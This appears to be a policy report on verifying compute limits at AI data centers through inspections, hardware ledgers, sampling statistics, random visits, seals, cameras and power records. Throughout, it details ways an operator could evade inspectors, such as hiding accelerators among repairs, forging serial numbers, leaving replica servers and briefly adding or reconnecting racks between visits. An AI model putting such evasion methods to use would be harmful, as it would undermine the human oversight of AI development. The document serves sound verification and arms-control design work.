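A photograph with the rack doors open is the cheapest addition to a scan. It can record model names, port connections and the height of each server. The air-cooled DGX H100 is about 36 centimetres tall, for example, and the air-cooled DGX B300 is about 44. But operators can change labels, and a familiar front panel may have different chips behind it.

Inspectors therefore need to read the accelerators' serial numbers and open a sample of servers. Opening a server is fairly simple, since a GB300 compute tray is 44 millimetres high, weighs 29 kilograms and has a cover that comes off without tools. The refitted hall has 1,332 of these trays. If the operator put undeclared accelerators in 5 percent of them, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, by the same formula as at Rokkasho. Opening all 60 would temporarily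 take 240 accelerators out of service. The secret chip codes that Scher and Thiergart propose could also help catch forged serial numbers.

A switch inventory covers the network if it lists types as well as numbers. NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switch carries 102.4 terabits a second, four times the 25.6 terabits of the InfiniBand switches in the GB200 design, so an operator could halve the number of switches and still double the network's capacity. Management software can list which ports are connected, but the operator controls that software. Inspectors should trace a random sample of fibres by hand and compare them with the list. Neither check would reveal settings that the operator changes back after the inspectors leave.

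Inspectors can trace the breakers to find the upper limit on a hall's power and cooling, and read the meters to find the actual use. A good time to set a baseline is commissioning, when engineers test a new or refitted hall before it opens. ASHRAE's *Commissioning and Performance Validation* describes five levels of testing. The last two run the systems under varied conditions and simulated failures. It recommends that operators keep the recorded data as a baseline. Inspectors could watch those tests, as they watched JNFL calibrate its tanks at Rokkasho, and keep a copy of the results on site. If the hall later drew more power than it had in the tests, they would know that the operator had enlarged a feed, even if every rack was still in place.

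## Hardware churn in large AI clusters and the baseline that goes out of date

The baseline recorded when a data hall is commissioned slowly goes out of date once training starts, because technicians reseat cables, exchange servers and fit new parts every day. This hardware churn, the routine failure, repair, replacement and upgrading of equipment, gives an operator an innocent explanation for almost any difference an inspector finds. How plausible that explanation is depends on the amount of churn, which has to be estimated indirectly because operators publish far more about interrupted training runs than about replaced parts.

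### Interruptions, faults and replacements

Most estimates start from Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100 accelerators. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, and about 78 percent of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions and their memory another 72. Tom's Hardware extrapolated an annual failure rate of about 9 percent from these figures, which matches a simple sum:

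*(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 0.09*

The calculation counts every interruption as a failed accelerator, but one faulty machine can interrupt a run many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, in which 37 interruptions involving corrupted calculations came from seven servers. Some interruptions involve no fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts in three months, mainly because engineers wanted to change the code.

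Even real faults are often fixed without a new part. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline for a series of tests that lasts many hours. If it fails them, software picks the unit most likely at fault from more than 100 replaceable ones and prescribes a repair. A technician makes the repair, and the tests start again. Many failures need only a reseat, in which the technician unplugs a part and plugs it back in.

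*From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that when technicians repaired network cards in Meta's servers, they replaced the card in only 2.9 percent of cases for Meta's own design and 6.7 percent for one bought from a supplier. If accelerator faults led to replacement at the same rates, the 220 faults in the Llama 3 run would have required 6 to 15 new accelerators, equivalent to 0.3 to 0.6 percent a year. Accelerators probably need replacing more often, since software and compatibility problems caused about 60 percent of the repairs to Meta's own card.

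*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) also points to a low replacement rate, in this case on Delta, an American research supercomputer. The study found 63,253 errors in 855 days, but a single accelerator produced more than half of them. One kind of serious memory fault affected six of the 848 accelerators studied, and another kind affected four. Staff probably replaced these accelerators, which would be 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year, not counting replacements for other faults.

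Other clusters did much worse. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of the 18,688 accelerators in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The accelerators lasted about 2.8 years on average, from which the model derives a failure rate of 0.3 a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's figure of 2 to 5 percent hardware failures a month, with many machines needing vendor repair. Failure rates also change as a cluster ages. In the cluster described in *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), the daily failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent as engineers fixed recurring problems.

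None of these studies counts how many accelerators a large AI site replaces in a year. For a worked example, 5 to 9 percent a year is a reasonable assumption. The upper figure is the Llama 3 extrapolation and the lower is a round number. The true rate at a given site could be ten times lower or several times higher.

### Which changes alter capacity

Repairs are only one kind of churn, and the kinds differ in what they do to a site's training capacity.

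| Kind of change | Example | Effect on training capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like repair | A technician replaces a dead accelerator with the same model | None |
| Relocation | A spare server takes the place of a failed one, or servers move to another hall | None for the site as a whole, but the largest single cluster can grow |
| Upgrade | Newer accelerators go into the same positions | Rises, even if the number of accelerators falls |
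| Expansion | More accelerators of the same model | Rises roughly in proportion |

Relocation depends on spare machines, and large sites need many of them. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports training on 60 servers with four more in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and each time the team replaced the failed server with a reserve. Cui and colleagues projected from simulations that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures, which is 5,000 to 20,000 accelerators at a site of 100,000. If the operator declares only the machines in use, it can later switch on thousands of spares without any new deliveries. The declared total should therefore include every accelerator on site, whether or not it is running.

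Upgrades have the largest effect on capacity. How often they happen is uncertain, but company accounts give some indication, because companies spread a server's cost over the years they expect to use it. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use roughly five or six years, while an analyst it quotes puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three. Meta moved most of its servers to 5.5 years in 2025, from a range of four to five, according to Hudson Labs, and Oracle went from five years to six, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. These are accounting estimates, and an operator can keep a server longer or sell it sooner. But lives of three to six years would mean replacing between a sixth and a third of the hardware each year.

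Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and replaces a fifth of them in one year with B200s on the same power supply. By the figures used for Colossus, it would have 6,600 fewer accelerators and 14 percent more computing capacity. If the declaration gave only a total number of accelerators, the site could also add thousands of undeclared ones without exceeding that number.

### An extra 2 percent among the repairs

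An undeclared expansion of 2 percent at this site would add 2,000 accelerators, enough to fill about 28 of the 72-accelerator racks or 250 ordinary eight-accelerator servers. If the operator brings them in evenly over a year, between five and six arrive each day. The table compares them with the accelerators that arrive for legitimate reasons.

| Legitimate replacements | Per year | Per day | Hidden share of all new accelerators |
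|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs at 0.5 percent | 500 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Repairs at 5 percent | 5,000 | 14 | 29% |
| Repairs at 9 percent | 9,000 | 25 | 18% |
| Repairs at 5 percent, plus a five-year refresh | 25,000 | 68 | 7% |
| Repairs at 9 percent, plus a five-year refresh | 29,000 | 79 | 6% |

The refresh rows assume that the operator replaces 20,000 accelerators a year. In practice, the operator would probably refit whole halls at a time, which would concentrate the replacements into a few very large changes and make undeclared changes easier to spot during the rest of the year.

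If accelerators failed independently at a known rate of 9 percent, the number of repairs in a year would rarely differ from 9,000 by more than about 200, so 2,000 more would be obvious. But the inspectors don't know the rate. The difference between 5 and 9 percent is 4,000 accelerators, twice the size of the expansion, so an operator could attribute the hidden machines to an unusually high number of memory chip failures.

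Serial numbers could change even faster than accelerators fail. If technicians replace a whole eight-accelerator server whenever one accelerator fails, 5,000 failures change up to 40,000 serial numbers. An inspector who compared last year's list with the installed machines would find that much of it no longer matched, even if the site had followed every rule.

### A baseline of the parts that change slowly

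One response is to leave the accelerators out of the baseline and record only the power supply, cooling, floors, walls and cable routes, which rarely change. Inspectors could compare these with scans and photographs, and almost any difference would be worth asking about.

Such a baseline gives an upper limit on how many chips the site can run, and that limit is too high to reveal a 2 percent expansion. The 100,000 H100s draw about 139 megawatts. If the site can supply 150 megawatts, it has room for another 7,900, and the 2,000 hidden ones need only 2.8 megawatts. Inspectors would detect an expansion only when the operator added about 8 percent more chips and had to build new power equipment. They would also miss the upgrade to B200s, which fits within the existing power supply and might not show in a scan.

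Cable routes have the same limit. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024) describes Google's TPUv4 supercomputers, each of which has 64 racks of 64 accelerators. Fixed fibres connect every rack to 48 optical switches. Before each job, software sets which racks work together by turning tiny mirrors in the switches, which takes milliseconds. A record of the fibres would stay accurate for years, but it would show inspectors only that up to 4,096 accelerators could work together, not whether they had. Once the switches are in place, Google can also put new racks to work as soon as they arrive, so the fibre layout would give little warning of expansion.

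A baseline of a cluster's cabling should describe the trays and the points they connect, because a record of individual fibres would soon go out of date. Converge Digest reports a Google engineer's estimate that a typical TPUv4 cluster has about a million optical links and that 0.004 percent of them, or about 40, fail each day.

### Why nuclear plants can declare changes one by one

The IAEA can ask for advance notice of each change to essential equipment because such changes are rare. If a state had to revise its design information after every AI accelerator repair, it would submit 14 to 25 revisions a day for one site.

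Nuclear plants do have something that moves this often, which is the nuclear material itself. Uranium cylinders arrive at an enrichment plant and leave it continually, and the operator enters them in its accounts without revising the design information. In a data center, the building and its power supply resemble the design of a plant, but accelerators behave more like material. They could have accounts of their own, using the same balance:

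*N₂ = N₁ + I − R*

The number of accelerators that should be there now is *N₂* = *N₁* + *I* − *R*, where *N₁* is the number at the last visit, *I* the number brought in since, and *R* the number removed. Repairs add equally to *I* and *R*, so they don't change the total, while an expansion adds only to *I*. The calculation has to be done separately for each accelerator model, because an upgrade that replaces old accelerators with the same number of newer ones also leaves the total unchanged.

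Accelerators come in whole units, so inspectors can count them without measurement error, which is an advantage over accounting for uranium. A disadvantage is that their serial numbers are easy to fake.

### A running ledger, checked by sampling

A ledger would list every accelerator that enters or leaves the site, with its model, serial number, position and the date of the move. Operators already record much of this for their own purposes. Google's TPUv4 database covers racks, machines, chips and the cables to the optical switches, and Zu and colleagues call it the "source of truth" for scheduling jobs. Wen and colleagues train their software on records of past repairs, which list the actions technicians took on each component until the machine passed its tests.

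These records are more reliable about what technicians did than about why. In Meta's network-card repairs, automated diagnosis identified the true cause only 49 percent of the time for the company's own card and 31 percent for the other. An inspector should therefore put little weight on a ledger entry's stated cause, such as a memory fault, and more on the serial numbers of the parts that came in and went out.

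The operator controls the ledger and could rewrite it before a visit. To make such changes detectable, the operator could send the inspecting body a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's entries, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them later. The entries could stay in the building, like the drawings at Rokkasho.

Inspectors would then compare the ledger with the hall. Suppose the 2,000 hidden accelerators are in 250 servers and the other 100,000 are in 12,500. The hidden servers are about 2 percent of the total. If inspectors open 150 servers at random and check their contents against the ledger, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one hidden server. As with racks, they have to count the positions themselves before choosing which servers to open.

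If the operator disguises the expansion as repairs, inspectors can check for it with much less work by asking to see accelerators that the ledger lists as removed. The operator would record 2,000 new accelerators as replacements and keep the old ones running. At a repair rate of 9 percent, 2,000 of the 11,000 removals in the ledger would then be false, a much larger share than the hidden accelerators make up of the site. Inspectors who asked to see 15 removed accelerators, chosen at random, would have a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one that was still in use. With a five-year refresh under way, they would need to ask for about 45.

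Removed hardware has to remain traceable for this to work. Some of it goes back to the manufacturer, whose records would give inspectors a second account that the operator doesn't keep. IBM's failures often needed vendor repair, and in the cluster of about 2,000 accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), outside servicing schedules were the main limit on how fast servers came back. The operator could store scrapped units until the next visit or destroy them in front of a camera. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose could also help count hardware arriving at the loading dock.

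An operator that smuggled in 2,000 accelerators and recorded none of them would pass the check on removals. Inspectors would then have to rely on opening servers to find them. That could fail too if each hidden accelerator carried a forged serial number matching a declared one elsewhere in the building, because inspectors sampling 150 servers would be unlikely to see both accelerators with the same number.

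### Tolerance bands and advance notice

The draft questionnaire for data centers allows a margin around the declared total. This rule is simple, but a 2 percent margin would let the operator keep all 2,000 extra accelerators, and a 1 percent margin would still allow 1,000. Inspectors should also keep comparing the site with its original declaration, as they would with a reference scan. If they reset the total each year to whatever they found, the site could grow by about 5 percent in five years without exceeding a 1 percent margin.

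The band only needs to cover accelerators in transit. Their number is the daily failure rate multiplied by the days each one is away. As a rough guide, Meta's network-card repairs took between 5 and 8 days on average. With 14 to 25 failures a day, about 70 to 200 accelerators would be away at once, or at most 0.2 percent of the site. But if a whole server with eight accelerators is sent away after every failure, the number could reach 1,600, and the band would have to be almost as wide as the expansion it is meant to help detect. A ledger that marks accelerators as "away for repair" avoids this, because inspectors can subtract them.

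The draft questionnaire would also require advance notice of upgrades and larger expansions but not of repairs, which the operator could record directly in the ledger. This would limit paperwork. If the operator refits hall by hall, a five-year refresh at the example site might need a handful of notices a year, compared with thousands of repairs. Inspectors would also know from the notices when to come and record a new baseline.

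The rule depends on a strict definition of repair. If the operator replaced 5,000 to 9,000 failed H100s a year with B200s, by exchanging whole servers, and called it maintenance, capacity would rise by 7.5 to 13.5 percent a year without any notice. A repair should therefore mean replacing failed chips with the same number of the same model. If the manufacturer no longer sells that model, the operator would have to give notice of even the smallest replacement. The rule also doesn't detect an operator that fails to give notice, so it still needs the ledger and the samples.

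The options can be used together, with notice for upgrades, the ledger for repairs, and the slow-changing baseline for the limits of the building. The ledger should include a narrow tolerance band to cover delays and clerical mistakes.

### What false alarms cost

Technicians make mistakes, so some ledger entries will be wrong even at an honest site. If 1 server in 200 has an incorrect entry, inspectors who sampled 150 servers would find at least one mismatch on 53 percent of visits to an honest site, compared with 98 percent at the site with the hidden expansion. If 1 site in 100 is hiding an expansion, only about 2 percent of the sites with a mismatch would be hiding one.

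A second, larger sample can separate honest sites from dishonest ones. In 1,000 servers, inspectors would expect about 5 mismatches at an honest site and 25 at a dishonest one. If they raise an alarm only at 13 or more, they would flag less than half a percent of honest sites and miss less than half a percent of dishonest ones, and about 90 percent of the sites that fail both rounds would be dishonest. The drawback is that inspectors would open 8 percent of the servers at more than half of the honest sites they visit. If they first asked about each mismatch and checked a few dozen removed accelerators, they would settle many cases while opening fewer servers.

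The computing time an operator loses to an inspection depends on whether servers are removed one at a time or together. In an ordinary training run, losing one server stops the rest. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 accelerators takes up to 10 minutes. If inspectors removed 150 servers one at a time, the whole site would lose up to 25 hours. A site of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, so the removals would add about as many interruptions as two days of ordinary failures. If technicians removed all 150 during a single pause, the site would lose up to 10 minutes, plus the work of those servers while they were out. Meta's newer method, which lets most of the job continue while one part recovers, cuts the stall to about 3 minutes.

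Frequent false alarms would also give operators a reason to overstate how many accelerators they have. An operator that expects trouble over every mismatch might declare 110,000 when it has 100,000, and the surplus would give it room to expand unnoticed. Accusing a government over a typing error would make the inspecting body's next accusation less credible, and inspectors who have traced hundreds of mismatches to careless technicians may stop looking closely at new ones.

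## Changes made and undone between inspections

Inspectors who open servers and check the ledger can find hidden accelerators only if the accelerators are still in the building. An operator could install them after one visit, use them for a training run and remove them before the next. At Fordow, Iran's change was still in place when inspectors returned five days after their previous visit. To detect a reversible change, inspectors have to arrive while it is in place or find evidence the operator left behind.

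Suppose a declared site has 1,000 racks, and the operator secretly fills 50 of them with GB300 systems of 72 accelerators each. The operator uses these 3,600 accelerators to train a model for 60 days, then puts the old equipment back. If each accelerator is equivalent to 2.5 H100s and 35 percent of its peak rate goes into useful calculation, the training run uses about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which a developer must notify the European Commission, and 16 times the limit in the draft treaty.

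Removing the racks does not undo the violation, because the operator keeps the trained model. The operator of an enrichment plant that briefly made highly enriched uranium would also keep the product. But uranium particles could settle on the plant's equipment and turn up in swipe samples long afterwards, while a training run leaves no such residue.

### The chance that a visit falls within the run

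If the operator knows the date of a yearly visit, the chance of catching a two-month run is zero, because the operator can start when the inspectors leave and still have ten months afterward to restore the hall.

Now suppose inspectors come once a year on a random day that the operator cannot predict. The chance that they come during the run is

*P = d / T*

where *d* is the length of the run and *T* is the period from which inspectors pick the day. The run covers 60 of the 365 days on which they might come, and all the days are equally likely, so the chance is about 16 percent. The operator would escape five times out of six.

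With more visits the odds change. Suppose inspectors come at random times, twelve times a year on average, and the date of one visit gives no clue to the date of the next. Then

*P = 1 − e^(−λd)*

where *λ* is the average number of visits per year and *d* is the length of the run as a fraction of a year. The product *λd* is the number of visits to expect during the run, here 12 × 60/365, or about 2. The term *e^(−λd)* is the chance that no visit happens at all. It comes from dividing the run into *m* short intervals, each with a small chance *λd/m* of a visit. The chance that all of them pass without one is *(1 − λd/m)ᵐ*, which approaches *e^(−λd)* as the intervals get shorter. Here it is 14 percent, so the chance of at least one visit is 86 percent.

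The IAEA treats events at nuclear plants in much the same way. It uses how often inspectors perform a check and how long the evidence of an event lasts to calculate the chance that the two coincide. When it samples items, it commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. To detect a 60-day run with those probabilities, inspectors would need to make an average of 1.4, 4.2 or 14 random visits a year, even if every visit during the run exposed it.

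Inspectors could do better with the same number of visits by picking one random day in each calendar month. A 60-day run nearly always includes a whole calendar month, and therefore at least one visit. The drawback is that after each visit, the operator knows that inspectors won't return until the next month. If they come on 3 June, an operator that can move racks quickly has nearly four weeks to make and undo changes undetected.

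Even frequent inspections can miss a training run if the operator knows the dates, because it can pause the run and resume from saved results. Suppose inspectors come every 30 days, and the operator needs five days to install the 50 racks and five to remove them. It could train for 20 days between visits and complete a 60-day run in three months without an inspector ever seeing an extra rack.

### Finding the altered racks

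Inspectors who are in the building during the run can still miss the alterations, because they open only some of the racks. If they check 60 of the 1,000 racks at random, the formula from Rokkasho gives a chance *q* of about 95 percent that they find at least one of the 50 altered ones.

Inspectors have to draw the sample from all 1,000 racks, including those that the operator says hold only storage.

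For a single random visit a year, the chance of detection is the product of the two steps, 0.16 × 0.95, which is still about 16 percent. For visits averaging twelve a year, the product is 0.86 × 0.95, or 82 percent. This is slightly too low, since two or more visits may fall within the run and inspectors draw a new sample each time. Counting only the visits that would succeed gives

*P = 1 − e^(−λqd)*

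which is 85 percent. The calculation rests on several assumptions of independence:

- The operator cannot learn the visit dates in advance, and does not time the run around them.
- A visit does not change the chance of another one the next day or the next week.
- Inspectors draw the racks at random after they arrive, and the operator cannot swap equipment before they open them.
- The number of altered racks is the same throughout the run, so the chance of finding one does not depend on the day of the visit.
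- An inspector who opens an altered rack always recognises it.

The formula depends on *λ* and *q* only through their product. Inspectors open 720 racks a year whether they make 12 visits and open 60 racks each time or make 24 visits and open 30. A 30-rack sample finds an altered rack only 79 percent of the time, but doubling the number of visits raises the chance of detection over the whole run from 85 to about 95 percent. Many short visits are therefore more likely to detect a change than a few thorough ones, although inspectors would spend more time travelling.

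The operator can adjust too, by using more accelerators for less time. The table keeps total computation the same and assumes that inspectors make twelve random visits a year and open 60 racks each time.

| Altered racks | Length of run | Chance that one visit during the run finds an altered rack | Chance of detection over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 120 days | 78% | 95% |
| 50 | 60 days | 95% | 85% |
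| 100 | 30 days | over 99% | 63% |
| 200 | 15 days | over 99% | 39% |

A short, large run is safer for the operator than a longer, smaller one. Opening more racks per visit hardly helps inspectors, because any visit during the run would already detect it. However, the operator would have to obtain and move four times as much hardware. Inspectors could also catch the operator installing or removing the racks, so the advantage of a short run is smaller than the table suggests.

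The last assumption on the list, that inspectors recognise what they see, can also fail. In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors alleged that people diverting AI servers had set out non-working replicas for a manufacturer's audit and again for an export inspection (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China*). The charges are unproven.

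An operator could also hide a temporary change by lending declared accelerators to a secret site for 60 days and leaving replicas in the racks. Inspectors should therefore have the servers they select perform a timed calculation, with the external network cables unplugged so that real accelerators elsewhere cannot supply the answer. A replica would produce no answer, and an older chip with a newer label would take too long.

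### What game theory adds

The formulas treat the operator's timing as fixed, but an operator would respond to the inspection schedule. Inspection games are mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources and an operator who may cheat each choose the best response to the other's strategy. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces these models to work on arms control in the 1960s.

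One group of models uses a critical time, which *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines as the time within which inspectors must detect a violation to meet the aims of an agreement. For a change that the operator will reverse, the length of the run is a natural choice of critical time, since little evidence may remain afterwards. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, divide a longer period into *L* stretches of this length and give the inspectors *k* visits. If false alarms are impossible, the inspectors' best plan is to give every stretch the same chance of a visit, *k/L*, and a cheating operator's best plan is to be equally likely to start in any stretch. If the schedule were uneven, the operator would choose a stretch with a lower chance of a visit. Six 60-day stretches and one visit give a chance of one in six, almost the same as the 16 percent above.

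The same model gives a condition for deterring the operator:

*(k / L) × (1 − β) > G / (G + F)*

Here *β* is the chance that a timely visit misses the violation, *G* is what the operator gains from an undetected run and *F* is what it loses if caught. The left side is the chance of being caught, and the right side is the chance at which the expected loss equals the expected gain.

With *β* at 5 percent, it takes four visits a year to deter an operator that would lose as much as it could gain. If the loss is nine times the gain, one visit is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors would have to visit in every stretch. Nobody can measure *G* and *F* for a government that thinks a training run will give it a military advantage, so the condition is more useful for showing that penalties can substitute for visits than for setting a schedule.

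Another result in the same book seems to undermine the case for random dates. It concerns a year with a full inspection at each end and one visit in between, in which inspectors want to discover any violation quickly. If the operator fixes its plan at the start of the year, a random visit holds the expected delay before discovery to 134 days. If the operator can wait to see when inspectors come, the expected delay is half a year, and Avenhaus and Krieger find that inspectors do just as well by announcing a visit at mid-year.

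But these models assume that a violation, once started, stays in place until inspectors find it. That assumption is reasonable for a secret extra tank in a plant, but not for server racks, which the operator can remove before an announced visit.

The choice between regular and random visits also depends on what good behaviour achieves. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer checking on a worker. In the model, periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. An operator that keeps to a limit on computing is more like the worker who delays breakdowns, although the comparison is loose because inspectors cannot dismiss an operator.

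### How quickly an operator can reverse a change

An operator can reverse a switch setting in seconds and a few cable connections within an hour, but needs days to remove racks. The operator is unlikely to tear out pipes, floors and power feeds before each inspection.

Suppose a crew can remove ten racks a day, so that clearing all 50 takes five days. The time the site has between learning of a visit and receiving the inspectors then decides how much is left to find:

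- With no notice, all 50 racks are still there, and a sample of 60 finds at least one about 95 percent of the time.
- With two days' notice, 30 remain, and the chance is 84 percent.
- With four days' notice, 10 remain, and the chance is 45 percent.
- With a week's notice, none remain.

The IAEA's model agreement sets a standard notice of one week for many routine inspections and 24 hours for plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. It also lets the agency carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

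The IAEA distinguishes an unannounced inspection, of which the state has no notice before inspectors arrive, from a random one, whose date the agency picks by chance. Data center inspections need to be both. The operator would have time to remove the racks if it learned a randomly chosen date a week ahead, or if unannounced visits always came in early June. Requiring inspectors to get a new visa for each trip would also give the state notice.

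Rules about working hours can also create safe periods. Avenhaus and Krieger note that inspections at any moment are hard to carry out, because a site might not grant access at a time like "Sunday at 2:17 a.m." A ban on weekend visits does little to protect a 60-day training run on extra racks, because the run spans many working days. The ban matters much more if the operator only has to connect two declared halls through their switches. A year has 104 weekend days, so the operator could complete 60 days of training on weekends alone, separating the halls every Monday.

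### Traces that outlast the run

Inspectors who arrive after a change has been undone may still find evidence of it. Installing 50 liquid-cooled racks in an air-cooled hall requires coolant pipes, and removing the racks leaves valves and pipe ends behind. The operator may also have drilled fixings into the floor, laid steel plates or fitted larger tap-off boxes to the busways. At 1,800 kilograms each, the racks weigh 90 tonnes in total, so moving them takes about five 20-tonne lorry loads in and five out. Delivery notes, gate logs and the carrier's records could all show these trips.

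Such traces lengthen the period in which a visit can succeed. If they last for a time *τ* after the run ends, *d + τ* replaces *d* in the formulas. With traces that last 90 days, one random visit a year has a 41 percent chance of falling while there is something to find, up from 16 percent, and visits averaging twelve a year have a 99 percent chance. If a trace lasts longer than a year, even a visit on a known date can succeed. Detection still depends on the inspectors noticing the trace and interpreting it correctly.

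A careful operator would try to prepare an innocent explanation for the traces in advance. It could declare extra pipes and power feeds as preparation for a future expansion, install them openly, and later connect racks to them for two months. If it removed the racks before inspectors returned, the hall would match its declaration. Inspectors should therefore pay most attention to declared spare capacity, even though the operator has reported it correctly. In a hall that is already liquid-cooled, swapping rack models with the same footprint would leave even fewer traces.

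### Seals on spare capacity

Seals can reveal changes that are undone before the next inspection. An inspector could switch off the breaker for a spare power feed, pass a wire through its handle and close the wire with a numbered seal. Anyone who later switched on the feed would have to break the seal, so inspectors could detect a 60-day run even if it ended months before their next visit. They could also seal the valves on spare coolant pipes and the covers over empty rack positions.

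Sealing a few large breakers is more practical than sealing hundreds of rack positions. It also limits all the hardware downstream, whichever cabinet it is in. Racks in daily use are unsuitable for sealing because technicians have to open them for repairs.

A seal protects only the route it closes. The operator could leave the spare feed alone and power hidden racks by switching off some declared ones or running a temporary cable from another breaker. An ordinary seal also doesn't record when someone broke it. An honest operator may have to break one to use a spare feed during a fault, so the rules would have to allow this and require a prompt report. Repeated emergencies would be a reason for an extra visit. Seals are the least intrusive of the available measures because they reveal almost nothing about what the computers are doing, but they take away some of the operator's reserve capacity.

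### Cameras

Cameras record what happens between visits. A picture every ten minutes is enough to capture the movement of 50 racks over several days. One camera would take 52,560 pictures a year and forty cameras about 2.1 million, so inspectors would need software to find the pictures that show a change.

A camera in an aisle records only the outside of the cabinets, so if the operator put new hardware in existing cabinets, inspectors would see technicians at work, as on any other day. A technician can also re-plug a fibre in the interval between two pictures. Lighting failures, blocked views and camera faults leave gaps in the record, and a cheating operator could arrange one for the days when it moves racks.

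Operators would object to cameras more than to seals, because pictures of a hall can reveal the customers and network layout they want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart want cameras mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Filming loading docks and other exits may be enough for that, and would show far less of the operator's business. The recorders could stay on site in a jointly sealed enclosure, and inspectors could review the pictures there.

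### Monitored entrances

Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring a facility's gate. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile with a stage similar to one on a banned missile, so the inspectors there had to check that no banned missiles left among the permitted ones. They could concentrate on vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

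A similar post at a data center could count accelerators entering and leaving. It would record extra racks when they arrived, even if no one visited the hall during the run, and the record would remain after the racks were removed.

Accelerators are much easier to smuggle than missiles. The 50 racks contain 900 compute trays, each weighing 29 kilograms, and a van could bring them in over many trips. Inspectors would have to open or X-ray nearly everything, including the steady flow of replacement parts for routine repairs. They would also have to know that the site had no other exit, and count the spares already inside on the first day.

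Portal monitoring is expensive and intrusive. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. The inspectors would see every supplier's deliveries and might delay urgent repairs. A lighter version would check only the loading dock and let staff bring in personal items after a scan, but it would miss small loads.

The entrance would also not help if the accelerators came from another declared site. An operator could lend the 3,600 accelerators from one data center to another and return them before inspectors visited the lender. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent "borrowing" and can catch it by inspecting several facilities at the same time or within a short period, so that the state cannot present the same material twice.

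Scher and Thiergart describe a way to detect such moves remotely by timing a chip's replies to servers around the world. Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so moving a chip 300 kilometres farther from a server would add about 3 milliseconds to the round trip. The method gives only the chip's rough position, so it can detect a move between cities but not between two halls. It fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies.

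### Power records

The 50 racks draw 6.75 megawatts, and over 60 days they use about 9,700 megawatt-hours. If the other 950 racks average 40 kilowatts each, or 38 megawatts in all, the 50 racks raise the site's consumption by 18 percent. An inspector who came months later could look for this increase in the meter readings, which remain after the equipment is removed.

The length of the run makes it easier to detect. Suppose the site's daily average normally varies by 1.9 megawatts. The increase is about 3.6 times that, so it could stand out on a single day and would be very hard to miss over two months. But customers' demand can also grow for two months, and the operator could hide the increase by switching off about 170 of the ordinary racks. Inspectors can interpret the total only if they know how much power the declared work should have used.

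The operator could alter its own electricity meters, but a utility keeps separate records for billing. A government that wanted to hide a run might control both the operator and the utility. Any turbines on the site, like those at Colossus, would need meters too. Daily totals reveal little about the work being done, but readings every second could show when training starts and stops, and perhaps something about the model. Inspectors should take the least frequent readings that can still reveal a run of the length that concerns them.

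Baker and colleagues propose a stricter form of this check, in which the computation an operator declares must add up to the total estimated from sensor readings, though the sensors are still largely untested. They define large-scale use as thousands of accelerators running for multiple months, which would cover the 60-day run but might not cover a 15-day run with 200 altered racks.

### Daily declarations and people

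Daily filings can remove the common excuse that the operator was about to report a change. For fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA combines random short-notice visits with a mailbox to which the operator sends operating data in near real time. The daily fingerprints of a data center's ledger could do the same job if the operator files them before it knows whether inspectors will come. The operator then could not use that excuse if inspectors found 50 unlisted racks. The mailbox does not make a visit more likely to happen during the run, and inspectors still have to check the entries to catch false ones.

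Temporary changes also leave witnesses, because electricians, drivers and technicians would have worked on the racks twice within a few months. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which need no new technology. How well these work depends on how many people take part in the violation, how loyal they are and whether they can lie convincingly. A state could threaten its own citizens, and interviews can expose trade secrets and employees' private affairs. An operator that moves the racks itself with a small, trusted crew takes longer, which gives inspectors more time to find the change on a random visit.

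### Changes that only affect the connections

The hardest case involves no extra accelerators. An operator could declare two halls as separate clusters, then join them for a 60-day run by changing switch settings. No equipment passes the gate, no one breaks a seal and the cameras record nothing unusual. If both halls were already busy, the power readings may hardly change. The operator can separate the halls again before arriving inspectors have signed in, so even an unannounced visit may find the declared arrangement.

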